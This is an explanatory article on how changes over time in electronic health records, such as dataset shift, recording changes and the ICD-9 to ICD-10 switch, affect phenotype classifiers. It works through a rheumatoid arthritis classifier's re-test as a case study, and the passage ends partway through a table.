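# How changes over time affect phenotype classifiers built on electronic health records

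## Phenotype classifiers and how their data change over time

An electronic health record is the digital file that a hospital or clinic keeps on each patient. It holds diagnosis and procedure codes, laboratory values, prescriptions, and free-text notes by doctors and nurses, nearly all timestamped. Most diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list in which E11 stands for type 2 diabetes. Staff write these entries to treat patients and to get bills paid. Researchers and health agencies also use them, for example to find every patient with asthma or to count the people with diabetes in a city.

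Often no single field in a health record shows whether a patient has a particular condition or trait, so someone has to infer it. In medical informatics, the inferred condition or trait is called a phenotype. A phenotype classifier is a set of rules or a trained model that decides from the record whether a patient has the phenotype. In *PhenoFit*, Wiley, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) cite literature reviews that found 66 classifiers for asthma, 30 for heart failure and 17 for heart attack. They also warn that a classifier's fitness is likely to vary over time, because clinical definitions, terminologies and documentation habits keep changing. An unchanged classifier that was accurate in 2015 can therefore be wrong about patients in 2025.

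### Building a classifier and checking it

The older way to build a classifier is to write down rules. Wandai, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence Estimates*, compared two rule sets for type 2 diabetes. The first counts a patient as diabetic on any one of several grounds:

- a glycated haemoglobin (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.5% or more
- a fasting glucose of at least 126 mg/dL
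- two random glucose readings of at least 200 mg/dL within two years
- diabetes codes on two occasions within two years
- a prescription for insulin outside pregnancy, or for any of 29 other drugs

The first rule set then excludes patients who appear to have type 1 diabetes, such as those with diabetes antibodies. The other rule set starts with similarly broad criteria but counts only patients with a diabetes code as diabetic. For adults aged 18 to 44 around Indianapolis in 2022, the first gave a prevalence of 4.1% and the code-based one 2.4%. Part of that gap may come from differences in population, since the two networks drew on different sets of clinics. The difference in rules still matters, because a change in coding habits would affect the code-based set much more. Drug lists also become outdated. The 29 drugs include semaglutide and tirzepatide, both fairly recent, and the other network's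 list has neither.

Training a classifier starts with patients whose charts clinicians have already labelled. A statistical method, such as logistic regression, then finds the weights on codes, drugs and words that best reproduce those labels. Rules are still common, however. The scoping review *Trends and opportunities in computable clinical phenotyping* found no machine learning in 46% of its studies, though it excluded papers that relied solely on traditional machine learning. Language models are now a third option for free text. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* compared GPT-4 with hand-written rules on the notes of 584 patients with Crohn's disease, and GPT-4 did as well or better.

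Whatever method they use, people who build phenotype classifiers need labels to test them against. These labels, called the reference standard, usually come from chart review, in which clinicians read the full record and decide whether the patient has the condition. Chart review is slow and expensive, and efforts to limit it affect which accuracy measures studies report. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of one family of phenotypes and found that 11 had measured only the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who truly have the phenotype. PPV takes less work to measure because reviewers need to read only the charts that the classifier flagged, but it does not show sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier flags.

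The reference standard also depends on how the condition is defined. Wiley and colleagues report heart attack classifiers with a PPV of 94.6% against one set of clinical criteria and 65.3% against another. If a guideline changes the criteria, a classifier's measured accuracy can change even when the patients and their records stay the same.

### Present conditions and future events

A phenotype classifier classifies a patient's present or past state, while a risk prediction model estimates the chance of a future event, such as death within 90 days. The two can use the same inputs and algorithms, but most of the evidence on change over time concerns risk prediction. For *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) searched the medical literature up to January 2021 for studies that had tried to keep a model accurate as its data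 changed. They screened 4,457 publications and kept 15, all on prediction models.

The likely reason is the cost of labels. Deaths and transfers to intensive care enter the record automatically, so anyone with access can score last year's predictions. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four deployed clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Transfers to intensive care became available as labels within 24 to 72 hours, and confirmed diagnoses after 2 to 8 weeks. Chart-review labels become available only if someone pays for a new round of chart review.

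Some of the evidence from prediction models also applies to phenotype classifiers. Both use the same codes and laboratory values, so a new coding system or laboratory interface affects both, and their accuracy is calculated in the same way. Other findings apply less well. Better treatment can lower the death rate among patients with identical records, which makes a mortality model less accurate but has no real counterpart when a classifier identifies who has diabetes. Similarly, a laboratory result that arrives six hours late harms a model that must warn a ward that night, but makes no difference to a classifier that uses the record a month later. The loss of accuracy in a prediction study is therefore a poor guide to how much a phenotype classifier will lose.

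### Prior, covariate and concept shift

Write X for the inputs that a classifier reads and Y for the patient's true status. The training data follow one joint distribution P(X,Y), and later patients may follow another. Statisticians call any such difference dataset shift. Since P(X,Y) can be split either as P(X|Y) × P(Y) or as P(Y|X) × P(X), they name special cases by the factor that moves:

- Prior shift, also called label shift: the condition becomes more or less common, while patients who have it look the same in the record as before. P_new(Y) ≠ P_old(Y), and P_new(X|Y) = P_old(X|Y).
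- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, for instance because a hospital starts to admit older patients, while a given record still implies the same chance of disease. P_new(X) ≠ P_old(X), and P_new(Y|X) = P_old(Y|X).
- Concept shift: the same record now implies a different chance of disease. P_new(Y|X) ≠ P_old(Y|X).

The use of semaglutide is a simple example of concept shift. Doctors first prescribed it for diabetes and later for weight loss as well, so a prescription became weaker evidence of diabetes.

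The categories overlap. By Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X), so a pure prior shift nearly always changes P(Y|X) as well. Guo and colleagues distinguish concept shift from prior shift by requiring P(X) to stay fixed under concept shift. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) counts any change in P(Y|X) as concept shift, which makes most prior shifts concept shifts too. Some writers use "conditional shift" to mean concept shift, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) uses it for a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed. The second meaning describes a recording change, in which staff write the same fact about the same patients in a new way.

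Which description fits best depends partly on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. Guo and colleagues link covariate and concept shift to settings where the inputs cause the outcome, as when frailty and infection lead to a later death. They link prior shift to settings where the disease causes the inputs, as when a disease changes the pixels in an image. A phenotype classifier mostly resembles the image case, because diabetes raises blood sugar, which leads to a code in the record. The match is imperfect because classifiers may also use age or sex, which no disease causes.

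### From illness to record

The formulas treat X as something that disease produces directly. In practice there are people in between. First a patient has the disease or does not. Then the patient has to seek care, and a clinician has to order the test. Finally someone has to write the code or the note. For a patient with the disease, the chance of ending up with a code is roughly

P(code | disease) = P(seen and tested | disease) × P(code | disease, seen and tested).

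Prevalence acts at the start of this path, before either factor. Workflow mainly affects the first factor, through opening hours, referral rules, test availability and electronic order sets. Coding practice affects the second. Guo and colleagues list causes of change along the same path. The patient population changes with new diseases and referral patterns. Clinical practice changes with guidelines, staff and reimbursement. Administrative changes include new record software and new code versions, such as the US switch from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015.

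Clinicians' decisions strongly affect the data in health records. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order, whatever the result, was associated with the odds of surviving three years. In 118 of the 174 tests where they compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. A blood test ordered at three in the morning, for example, suggests that a clinician was worried. These figures concern future survival, so they do not measure phenotype accuracy, but a classifier that uses test orders as inputs depends on the same ordering habits, which a hospital can easily change by issuing new instructions.

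Losses at the writing step can be large. In the Duke University health system data used by *RELEAP* (Yang, Pollak and colleagues, 2026), about 30% of patients reported a history of smoking in a structured field, but only about 10% had any smoking code. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* (Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues, 2026) had reviewers check 1,568 hospital admissions from 2016 to 2025 against laboratory criteria, without knowing how each admission had been coded. The E11 code for type 2 diabetes had a PPV of 94.2% and a sensitivity of 79.3%, so about one in five diabetic admissions lacked the code. Those patients all had blood sugar results on file, so the loss happened between the laboratory result and the coded discharge summary.

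One event can disturb several links at once. Sipka and colleagues illustrate pure prior shift with an outbreak in which one disease becomes more common but the symptoms of each disease stay the same. A real outbreak usually causes other changes too. Prevalence rises, which is prior shift, but worried people with mild symptoms also come in, which changes the mix of records and causes covariate shift. The hospital begins to test everyone on arrival, so a test order is no longer evidence that a clinician suspected the disease, and P(Y|X) changes. The reference standard may also shift, because chart reviewers find more mild cases once more patients have test results. Identifying which links changed is then more useful than deciding which of the three shifts happened, because the links determine what a hospital can do about the problem.

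### When prevalence falls

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier leaves unflagged, so the false positive rate here is 0.03. If π is the prevalence, then

PPV = 0.80π / (0.80π + 0.03(1 − π)).

At a prevalence of 10% this gives about 75%, and at 5% about 58%. The classifier treats each kind of patient as it did before, but there are half as many true cases to find and slightly more healthy people to flag by mistake. The table shows the counts for 10,000 patients at each prevalence. It also includes a third scenario, in which prevalence stays at 10% but half of the cases that the classifier used to catch are now recorded in a field that it does not read.

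| Situation | True cases | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 800 | 270 | 200 | 75% |
| Prevalence halves | 500 | 400 | 285 | 100 | 58% |
| Recording change halves sensitivity | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 600 | 60% |

In the two bad situations, the classifier flags nearly the same number of patients (685 and 670) and has a PPV of about 60%. But it misses 600 sick people after the recording change and only 100 in the other situation. Measuring only PPV, as 11 of the 20 validation studies that Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed did, could not reveal this difference.

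The Madrid figures show how prevalence affects the PPV of a real code. Diabetes was present in an estimated 23.2% of the hospital discharges, and this high prevalence contributed to the PPV of 94.2%. At 5% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 74%. PPV can also vary for reasons other than prevalence. Across the study's four hospital groups, it ranged from 90.8% to 98.0% and was lowest in the large teaching hospitals, although the prevalence of diabetes differed little. Gómez-Coronado-Martín and colleagues attribute these differences in PPV to coding.

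For a classifier that outputs a probability, pure prior shift has an exact remedy. Sipka and colleagues derive it from Bayes' theorem and credit earlier work by Saerens and others. With two classes it takes this form:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(new prior odds / old prior odds)

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and the prior odds are the odds of the prevalence. When prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, the ratio of new to old prior odds is 0.474. Every patient's log-odds change by the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −0.75. A probability of 0.75 becomes 0.59, and 0.50 becomes 0.32.

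The correction works only if P(X|Y) is unchanged, meaning that the records of people with the disease look as they did before, and so do the records of people without it. The old probabilities must also have been about right, a condition that *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes as rarely mentioned in the work that followed the original method. The correction also requires the new prevalence, which a hospital seldom knows.

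Two standard methods estimate prevalence without new labels. The first calculates it from the share of patients flagged. For the classifier above, that share is 0.80π + 0.03(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, so a flagged share of 6.85% implies a prevalence of 5%. The second, the expectation-maximisation method of Saerens and colleagues, starts from the old prevalence, corrects every patient's probability, takes the average as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

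Both corrections fail if P(X|Y) has changed. After the recording change in the table, the classifier flags 6.7% of patients, and working backwards gives a prevalence of 4.8%. An analyst would conclude that prevalence had halved and would lower every patient's probability, although prevalence had not changed and the records had got worse. Sipka and colleagues tested such corrections on images, including photographs of plants, where a species looks the same whatever its frequency, but the way a disease appears in health records can change.

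### AUROC, calibration and PPV

Two further measures apply to models that output a score or a probability. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% probability should have the condition. Analysts often summarise calibration by regressing the observed outcomes on the predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

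AUROC, calibration and PPV respond to different changes. AUROC depends only on how cases rank against non-cases. Pure prior shift leaves the distribution of scores within each group unchanged, so AUROC stays the same while calibration and PPV change. Covariate shift can lower AUROC without affecting calibration. For example, if a clinic begins to receive only borderline patients, a model with correct probabilities remains calibrated, but its AUROC falls because the cases and non-cases are now more alike. PPV also depends on the cut-off, so a hospital can change it by raising the threshold for a flag, without changing AUROC or calibration.

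In the review by Guo and colleagues, all 11 studies that measured calibration found that it had worsened over time. Of the 12 that measured discrimination, usually by AUROC, only three found a decline, and all three used data from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Eight of the 15 studies reported a change in the outcome rate, which would worsen calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. The calibration result is weak evidence of how often models decay, however, because the review included only studies that had applied a remedy, and people seldom build remedies for models that still perform well.

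One of the four systems in Kopanitsa's study estimated the risk of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 at validation to 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. Pure prior shift moves every log-odds by the same constant, which changes the intercept but leaves the slope at 1, so a change in base rates alone cannot explain the falling slope. Missing inputs had the strongest association with it, well ahead of outcome prevalence or demographics. The system most like a phenotype classifier, a diagnostic aid for outpatient clinics, held up better, with its AUROC falling from 0.84 to 0.82 and its slope from 1.02 to 0.85. Four systems in one organisation cannot establish a general rule, and the associations do not prove cause, but the results do show that an AUROC chart would have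 revealed little in the first six months.

### Testing on later years

Models are usually tested on a random part of the data that was set aside before training. Because that part comes from the same years as the training data, it cannot reveal change over time. Temporal validation trains the model on earlier years and tests it on later ones. Fernández-Narro and colleagues extended this approach using intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess for 2008 to 2019. They trained models to predict in-hospital death separately on each year and tested every model on held-out patients from all twelve years. Comparing these results can distinguish a slow decline in performance from a sudden break, provided the dates are accurate. In these records, anonymisation had made the dates imprecise, and an admission could be placed up to a year from its true date.

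Testing a model on a single later period cannot show whether a change in performance comes from the model ageing or from incidental differences between the periods. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, a study of child psychiatry consultations, tested its models on a later group of patients who came from a different mix of hospital departments and had different rates of several outcomes. The paper describes the result as a test across interrupted periods of service rather than as evidence of simple ageing.

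Labels are again the obstacle for phenotype classifiers, since someone must review charts from the later years too. In the Madrid study, two reviewers read the chart for each admission. PPV was 94.3% in 2016–2020 and 94.0% in 2021–2025. Sensitivity appeared to rise from 70.5% to 80.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 1 point to a gain of almost 21, so even a study of this size could not establish whether the ten-point rise was real. Language models may make chart review cheaper. *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* tested four models, including the now dated GPT-4, as substitutes for chart reviewers across ten diseases. Sensitivity ranged from 78% to 98% and specificity from 48% to 98%, depending on the model and the prompt. At the lower end of those ranges, errors in the labels would hide the drift they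 were meant to detect.

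## A rheumatoid arthritis classifier trained in 2010 and tested on later records

Rheumatoid arthritis is an autoimmune disease that inflames the joints and can erode nearby bone. Its diagnosis codes are weak evidence on their own, because many patients with a code turn out to have another joint disease or no clear diagnosis. In 2010 a team at two Boston hospitals published a classifier that combined the codes with drugs, laboratory results and doctors' notes. Ten years later some of the same researchers published a study that tested it again on newer records. Clinicians reviewed charts both times, so the two studies give unusually direct evidence of how a phenotype classifier's performance changes over time.

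### How the classifier works

Liao, Cai and colleagues (2010), in *Electronic Medical Records for Discovery Research in Rheumatoid Arthritis*, began with 29,432 adults at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital. Each had at least one ICD-9 code for rheumatoid arthritis or a closely related disease, or a test for anti-CCP antibodies, which are typical of the disease. Two rheumatologists read the charts of 500 of these patients, chosen at random, and found definite rheumatoid arthritis in 96 (19%). The other 404 counted as non-cases, including 84 who possibly had the disease.

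The structured inputs were diagnosis codes, electronic prescriptions and antibody results. A program called HITEx also searched the free text of notes and reports for diseases, drugs, antibody results and joint erosions, using lists of phrases that clinicians had compiled. It distinguished "anti-CCP positive" from "anti-CCP negative", but it counted a mention of a drug such as methotrexate, the most common treatment, even if the doctor had only considered prescribing it.

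A form of logistic regression that drops uninformative variables kept 14 of them. The score is a weighted sum:

log-odds of rheumatoid arthritis = constant + Σ (weight × standardised value of the variable)

Mentions of rheumatoid arthritis in the notes had the largest weight, 1.11, followed by the word "seropositive" at 0.74. The number of diagnosis codes had a weight of 0.66, and the logarithm of that number had a weight of 0.71. Erosions, methotrexate and a newer class of drugs called anti-TNF agents had smaller positive weights. Evidence of diseases that resemble rheumatoid arthritis lowered the score, with weights of −0.98 for juvenile arthritis codes, −0.57 for lupus codes and −0.51 for mentions of psoriatic arthritis.

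The team wanted a list of research patients with few false positives, so it chose a cut-off aiming for 97% specificity. The classifier flagged 3,585 people. To measure PPV, the rheumatologists reviewed another 400 patients whom at least one version of the classifier had flagged. PPV was 94%. Sensitivity was 63%, so the list left out more than a third of the true cases.

### The re-test

By the time of the retest, the hospitals had adopted ICD-10 codes and a new record system, and doctors were prescribing drugs missing from the original variable list. For *Impact of ICD10 and secular changes on electronic medical record rheumatoid arthritis algorithms*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2020) drew a new pool of patients with at least one rheumatoid arthritis code. They reviewed the charts of 200 patients chosen at random from this pool and of another 100 who had only ICD-10 codes for the disease.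 They used these patients to compare the published 2010 classifier, an updated version that also included ICD-10 codes and the new drugs, and a simple rule that required three or more diagnosis codes.

The table compares their results with those of Liao and colleagues. The specificities for 2010 are calculated from the PPV, the sensitivity and the 19% prevalence.

| Method | Specificity, 2010 | Sensitivity, 2010 | PPV, 2010 | PPV, re-test |
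|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 classifier, codes and notes | 99% | 63% | 94% | 91% (at 95% specificity) |
| Same classifier with ICD-10 codes and new drugs | – | – | – | 91% (at 95% specificity) |
| Classifier trained on structured data only | 98% | 51% | 88% | – |
| Classifier trained on notes only | 98% | 56% | 89% | – |
| Three or more diagnosis codes | 85% | 80% | 56% | 54% |
| One code and one arthritis drug | 81% | 66% | 45% | – |

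Among the patients with only ICD-10 codes, the updated classifier had a PPV of 93%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the 2010 classifier performed about as well on the new data as on the old. They also note that the PPV of the simple rule, which counts codes, had stayed stable, but it was poor in both periods.

### Prevalence and cut-offs in the two tests

The two PPVs for the classifier, 94% and 91%, are less comparable than they look. As the formula for PPV implies, a PPV of 91% at 95% specificity is possible only if the disease is fairly common among the patients tested. Even a classifier that caught every case would need

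prevalence odds ≥ 0.05 × 0.91 / 0.09 ≈ 0.51,

which is a prevalence of about 34%. In the 2010 pool it was 19%, and at that prevalence no classifier with 95% specificity could have had a PPV above 83%. So the re-test pool must have contained a much higher share of true cases. A different entry rule explains a little of this. The 2010 pool admitted 3,602 people who had an antibody test but no code, and leaving them out would have raised prevalence to about 22% if none of them had the disease.

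The higher prevalence also explains why the simple rule's PPV stayed stable even though counting codes had become much worse at separating patients with the disease from those without it. In 2010, 80% of cases had three or more codes, against about 15% of non-cases, so cases were 5.4 times as likely to meet the rule. In the later records, a PPV of 54% with a prevalence of at least 34% means that cases were at most 2.3 times as likely to meet it. These ratios are calculated from rounded figures in small samples, but the gap between them is too large for rounding to explain.

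The classifier's own performance is harder to compare because the cut-offs also differ. In 2010 it worked at about 99% specificity, while the re-test used 95%, which lets through five times as many false positives among people without the disease. Its sensitivity at the looser cut-off would be about 76% if 40% of the patients had rheumatoid arthritis, but only 51% if half did. The re-test shows that researchers could still use the old weights to assemble a list that was about 91% correct. It is weaker evidence that the classifier ranked patients as well as it had in 2010. A hospital that kept the old cut-off without checking it might also have seen a different specificity.

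Sample size adds further uncertainty. At 40% prevalence, the classifier would have flagged about 67 of the 200 random patients, 61 of them correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 96%. The true PPV could therefore have fallen by ten points since 2010, or not at all. The original estimate had a narrower interval, 91% to 96%, because Liao and colleagues had chosen flagged patients for their chart reviews. The published and updated versions both had a PPV of 91%, but with so few flagged patients, a difference of several points could easily go unnoticed. The samples are also far too small to examine subgroups such as patients taking only the newest drugs.

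### Did overlapping evidence protect the classifier?

The classifier's durability may be due to overlap among its inputs. A patient with rheumatoid arthritis usually has the codes, the drugs and the mentions in the notes, so if one source deteriorates, the others can still push the score over the cut-off. The 2010 results give this some support. A classifier trained on structured data alone had a PPV of 88%, and one trained on notes alone had 89%, so neither source was essential. The positive weights are also spread across sources. Of their total of 5.23, the seven variables from the notes account for 3.21 and the two code counts for 1.37.

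However, Liao and colleagues fitted each of those reduced classifiers separately. A deployed classifier that suddenly loses its codes keeps its old weights and cut-off. Its scores would drop, and it would miss more patients, even if most of those it still flagged did have rheumatoid arthritis.

The re-test also did not strictly remove a data source. Patients who had been in the system before October 2015 kept their ICD-9 codes, and the classifier counted codes over the whole record, so the published version could still count those codes. The crucial patients are those with only ICD-10 codes, for whom the published version would count no rheumatoid arthritis codes. The 93% PPV in that group came from the updated version, so it shows that the new codes can replace the old ones, but not whether the notes can make up for missing codes.

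Replacing the old codes was also easier for this disease than the size of the new code list suggests. *International Classification of Diseases Coding for Inflammatory Arthritides* (Zhu, Galivanche and colleagues, 2024) examined insurance claims for 5.15 million US patients with inflammatory arthritis. The number of available codes grew from 14 to 438, but only nine of the new codes were each used for more than 1% of patients. Under ICD-9, 76% of patients had the general code for rheumatoid arthritis. Under ICD-10, 53% had "rheumatoid arthritis, unspecified", and nine of the ten most common codes began with M05 or M06, covering 89% of patients. Rheumatologists did not use a wider range of codes than primary care doctors, and the range did not grow between 2015 and 2021. An analyst could therefore update the classifier by adding two families of codes to an existing count.

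The classifier's several sources of evidence, the mild change in codes, or both could explain the result. Huang and colleagues' data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A direct test would be to run the unmodified classifier on patients with only ICD-10 codes and measure how many true cases it misses.

Overlapping inputs can also produce misleading weights. In the 2010 classifier, a negative result for rheumatoid factor, an antibody that many patients with the disease have, slightly raised the score. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between negative rheumatoid factor results and positive anti-CCP results in the notes. The weight is harmless while doctors keep ordering the two tests in the same pattern. If they began to order rheumatoid factor more widely, for patients with ordinary joint pain, a negative result would still raise the score for people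 who probably don't have the disease.

### Longer records and changing codes

The simple counting rule probably declined because a patient's count of diagnosis codes can only grow, even if no new codes or drugs are introduced. Suppose a patient without rheumatoid arthritis receives a mistaken or provisional code once every five years on average, and that these codes arrive independently. The chance of having three or more is about 8% after five years and 58% after fifteen. A rule with a fixed threshold therefore becomes less specific as records get longer. It also becomes more sensitive, since patients who have the disease but were new to the hospital have time to accumulate codes. Two hospitals using the same rule in the same year can get different results because one hospital's records go back further.

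The 2010 classifier is partly protected against the effects of longer records. It ignores a code that falls within a week of an earlier one, so a single busy visit does not count several times. The logarithm also makes each additional code matter less, since going from 10 codes to 20 adds as much to that variable as going from 1 to 2. The plain count and the number of mentions in the notes are not scaled in this way. Cases in the re-test had a mean age of 65.5, compared with 60.4 in the original training set. This would fit an ageing group of patients with longer histories, but neither study measured how record length affects accuracy.

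A much larger series from England shows a fixed rule and its data moving apart over 17 years. Scott, Whittle and colleagues (2022), in *Rheumatoid arthritis, psoriatic arthritis, and axial spondyloarthritis epidemiology in England from 2004 to 2020*, used general practice records covering about a fifth of the country. Their rule accepts a patient with a rheumatoid arthritis code in either of two situations:

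- The patient later received a prescription for a disease-modifying drug, meaning one that slows the disease itself, and had no recorded alternative reason for it.
- The patient had codes on at least two dates, at least one of them a fairly specific code, and no later code for another inflammatory arthritis.

Among patients who had ever received a rheumatoid arthritis code, the share who met the rule rose from 80.7% in 2004 to 91.7% in 2012, then fell to 84.5% in 2020. Over time, more patients had codes on a second date, which made the rule easier to meet, but fewer had the more specific codes, which made it harder.

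Nobody reviewed the charts, so these percentages do not measure PPV or sensitivity. But they conflict with the rule's original validation, which found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 86% among patients with a code. At those values, the rule would select at most 84% of coded patients, even if all of them had the disease. A share of 91.7% means that either sensitivity or the false positive rate had risen, or that the original estimates never suited these practices. An analyst who used the original figures to correct a prevalence estimate for 2012 would get a prevalence above 100%.

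Payment incentives may have contributed to the change after 2012. In 2013, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays English practices for specified activities, began to cover rheumatoid arthritis. The yearly rate of new diagnoses was between 34.5 and 40.0 per 100,000 people from 2004 to 2012, and between 49.1 and 52.1 from 2013 to 2019. Such a sudden and lasting jump is more likely to come from a change in recording than from a real increase in the disease. The additional patients could have rheumatoid arthritis that practices had previously left uncoded, or they could have vaguer joint complaints. These possibilities would affect a classifier in opposite ways, and only chart review could distinguish them.

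The definition of a disease can also change. The same records show a rise in axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, after new classification criteria accepted evidence from magnetic resonance imaging as well as X-rays. Women made up 21.4% of patients who met the rule for the disease in 2004 and 29.0% in 2020. A classifier trained on the earlier patients would have learned from a more heavily male group.

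### When a drug becomes weaker evidence

A prescription is evidence for a disease only to the extent that patients with the disease take the drug more often than other patients do. In terms of odds,

odds of disease given the drug = prior odds × P(drug | disease) / P(drug | no disease).

The last ratio can fall because doctors start to use the drug for other conditions, which is how semaglutide became weaker evidence of diabetes. It can also fall because patients with the disease move to a newer treatment.

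The 2010 training set shows how much a drug's value as evidence of rheumatoid arthritis depends on how often doctors prescribe it for other conditions. Thirty of the 96 patients with rheumatoid arthritis had a coded prescription for an anti-TNF drug, as did 20 of the 404 without it, so 60% of the patients with a prescription had the disease. If doctors had prescribed these drugs to twice as many patients without rheumatoid arthritis and the same number with it, the share would have been 30 out of 70, or 43%. Methotrexate was already weaker evidence, since 33 patients with the disease and 39 without it had a prescription, a share of 46%.

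The accuracy of rules that use drug evidence also varies with the setting. In Boston, requiring one diagnosis code and one disease-modifying drug gave a PPV of 45%. In US Veterans Health Administration records, *Identification of rheumatoid arthritis patients* found a PPV of 30.9% for two codes at least six months apart and 60.4% when a disease-modifying drug was also required. Adding the requirement of a rheumatoid arthritis code at the patient's latest visit to a rheumatology clinic raised the PPV to 91.4%. This last requirement should also be less affected than a code count as records grow, because a specialist who abandons the diagnosis stops entering the code, while the earlier codes remain in the total.

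New drugs cause the opposite problem, since a fixed list cannot include them. For example, the anti-TNF drug adalimumab was not available as a coded prescription in Liao and colleagues' data, so they searched for it in the notes. The notes mentioned an anti-TNF drug for 47 of the 96 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, while 30 had a coded prescription for one. Some of the additional mentions would have been of past or proposed treatments, but the notes still let the classifier find patients whose drug was missing from the structured data.

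The English rule handles other uses of a drug by checking the five years before the first prescription for a code that would explain the prescription. This works for the indications that Scott and colleagues listed. When doctors find a new use for one of the drugs, someone has to add the corresponding codes, or the rule will count those prescriptions as evidence of rheumatoid arthritis.

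## The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015

On 1 October 2015, US hospitals, clinics and insurers switched from ICD-9-CM, the American version of the ninth revision, in use since 1979, to ICD-10-CM. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems Across the Transition*, examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people and found that 99.8% of diagnoses that October used the new codes. Researchers could update the rheumatoid arthritis classifier by adding two families of ICD-10 codes, but many other conditions were harder to convert to the new codes.

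The number of available diagnosis codes rose from roughly 13,000 to 68,000, though exact counts vary with the edition. According to the CDC's background page, *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition*, the new codes can record which side of the body is affected, the trimester of a pregnancy and the severity of an injury. Some cover things that had no code before, such as underdosing. ICD-10 also reordered several chapters and moved some conditions to different groups.

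The switch to ICD-10 is an unusually clear example of a change in recording alone, because patients were about as healthy on 1 October 2015 as on the day before. If the apparent prevalence of a disease jumped overnight, the likely causes are the codes, the software or the people who chose the codes.

### Old codes without a single successor

The federal government published lookup files called the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) for translating codes between ICD-9 and ICD-10 in either direction. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tells users in its guide, *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2015), not to treat the files as a one-to-one list. Each row links an old code to a possible new one and has a flag showing whether the match is approximate, as most are. Ellis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of ICD-9-CM codes have a one-to-one match.

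The ICD-9 code for microscopic blood in the urine, 599.72, has two possible ICD-10 replacements: R31.1 for a benign form and R31.2 for all others. An analyst who has only the old code cannot tell which one applies. ICD-9 was sometimes more detailed. For example, it had seven codes for a primary tuberculous infection, depending on how the laboratory had confirmed it, and the guide links them all to one ICD-10 code. For pregnancy, the old codes recorded whether the patient had delivered, while the new ones record the trimester, so neither can be worked out from the other.

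Some ICD-10 codes combine diagnoses that needed separate codes under ICD-9. Severe sepsis with septic shock, for example, took two ICD-9 codes but takes one ICD-10 code, R65.21. A classifier that counts codes can therefore give the same patient a lower score after the switch, even if its code list is complete.

The way diagnosis codes are mapped can change how many patients are counted as having a heart attack. Insurers and researchers use systems that group codes into a few hundred categories, because there are too many codes to analyse one by one. Cardiologists divide heart attacks into two types, STEMI and non-STEMI, by a pattern on the electrocardiogram. HHS-HCC, the grouping system that the US health department uses to adjust payments between insurers, did not count non-STEMI codes as heart attacks until 2015. Another federal system, AHRQ-CCS, was already doing so before then.

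Ellis and colleagues applied both HHS-HCC and AHRQ-CCS to the same claims. Under HHS-HCC, the monthly rate of heart attacks rose at the switch by 131.5%, or about 1.2 per 10,000 people, from a base of 0.88 per 10,000. The rate for the neighbouring category, unstable angina and other acute heart disease, fell by 31.6%, or about 0.9 per 10,000. Under AHRQ-CCS, the heart attack rate hardly changed. More than half of the patients whom HHS-HCC counted as having a heart attack after the switch were included because of the new mapping. These patients did have heart attacks, so the category had become more complete, but a model trained on the earlier data would have learned what "heart attack" implied from a different group of patients.

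### How many diagnostic categories jumped

To find out how common such jumps were, Ellis and colleagues used an interrupted time series, a method that fits a trend before a known date and measures how the data depart from it afterwards. Their claims ran from January 2010 to December 2017 and covered people under 65 with private insurance, on average 22.1 million a month. For each category they calculated the share of people with at least one diagnosis in each month and fitted a model that amounts to

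rate = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − t₀) + seasonal terms,

where t is the month, t₀ is October 2015, and D is 0 before the switch and 1 after it. The coefficient c measures the immediate jump, and d measures the change in slope. Ellis and colleagues called a change large if it was at least 20% of the September 2015 rate, and they used a strict significance threshold because they were testing hundreds of categories.

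They did this for HHS-HCC, AHRQ-CCS and the broad World Health Organization (WHO) chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system.

| Grouping system | Categories | Jumped by 20% or more at the switch | 20% or more off the old trend by December 2017 | 50% or more off by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
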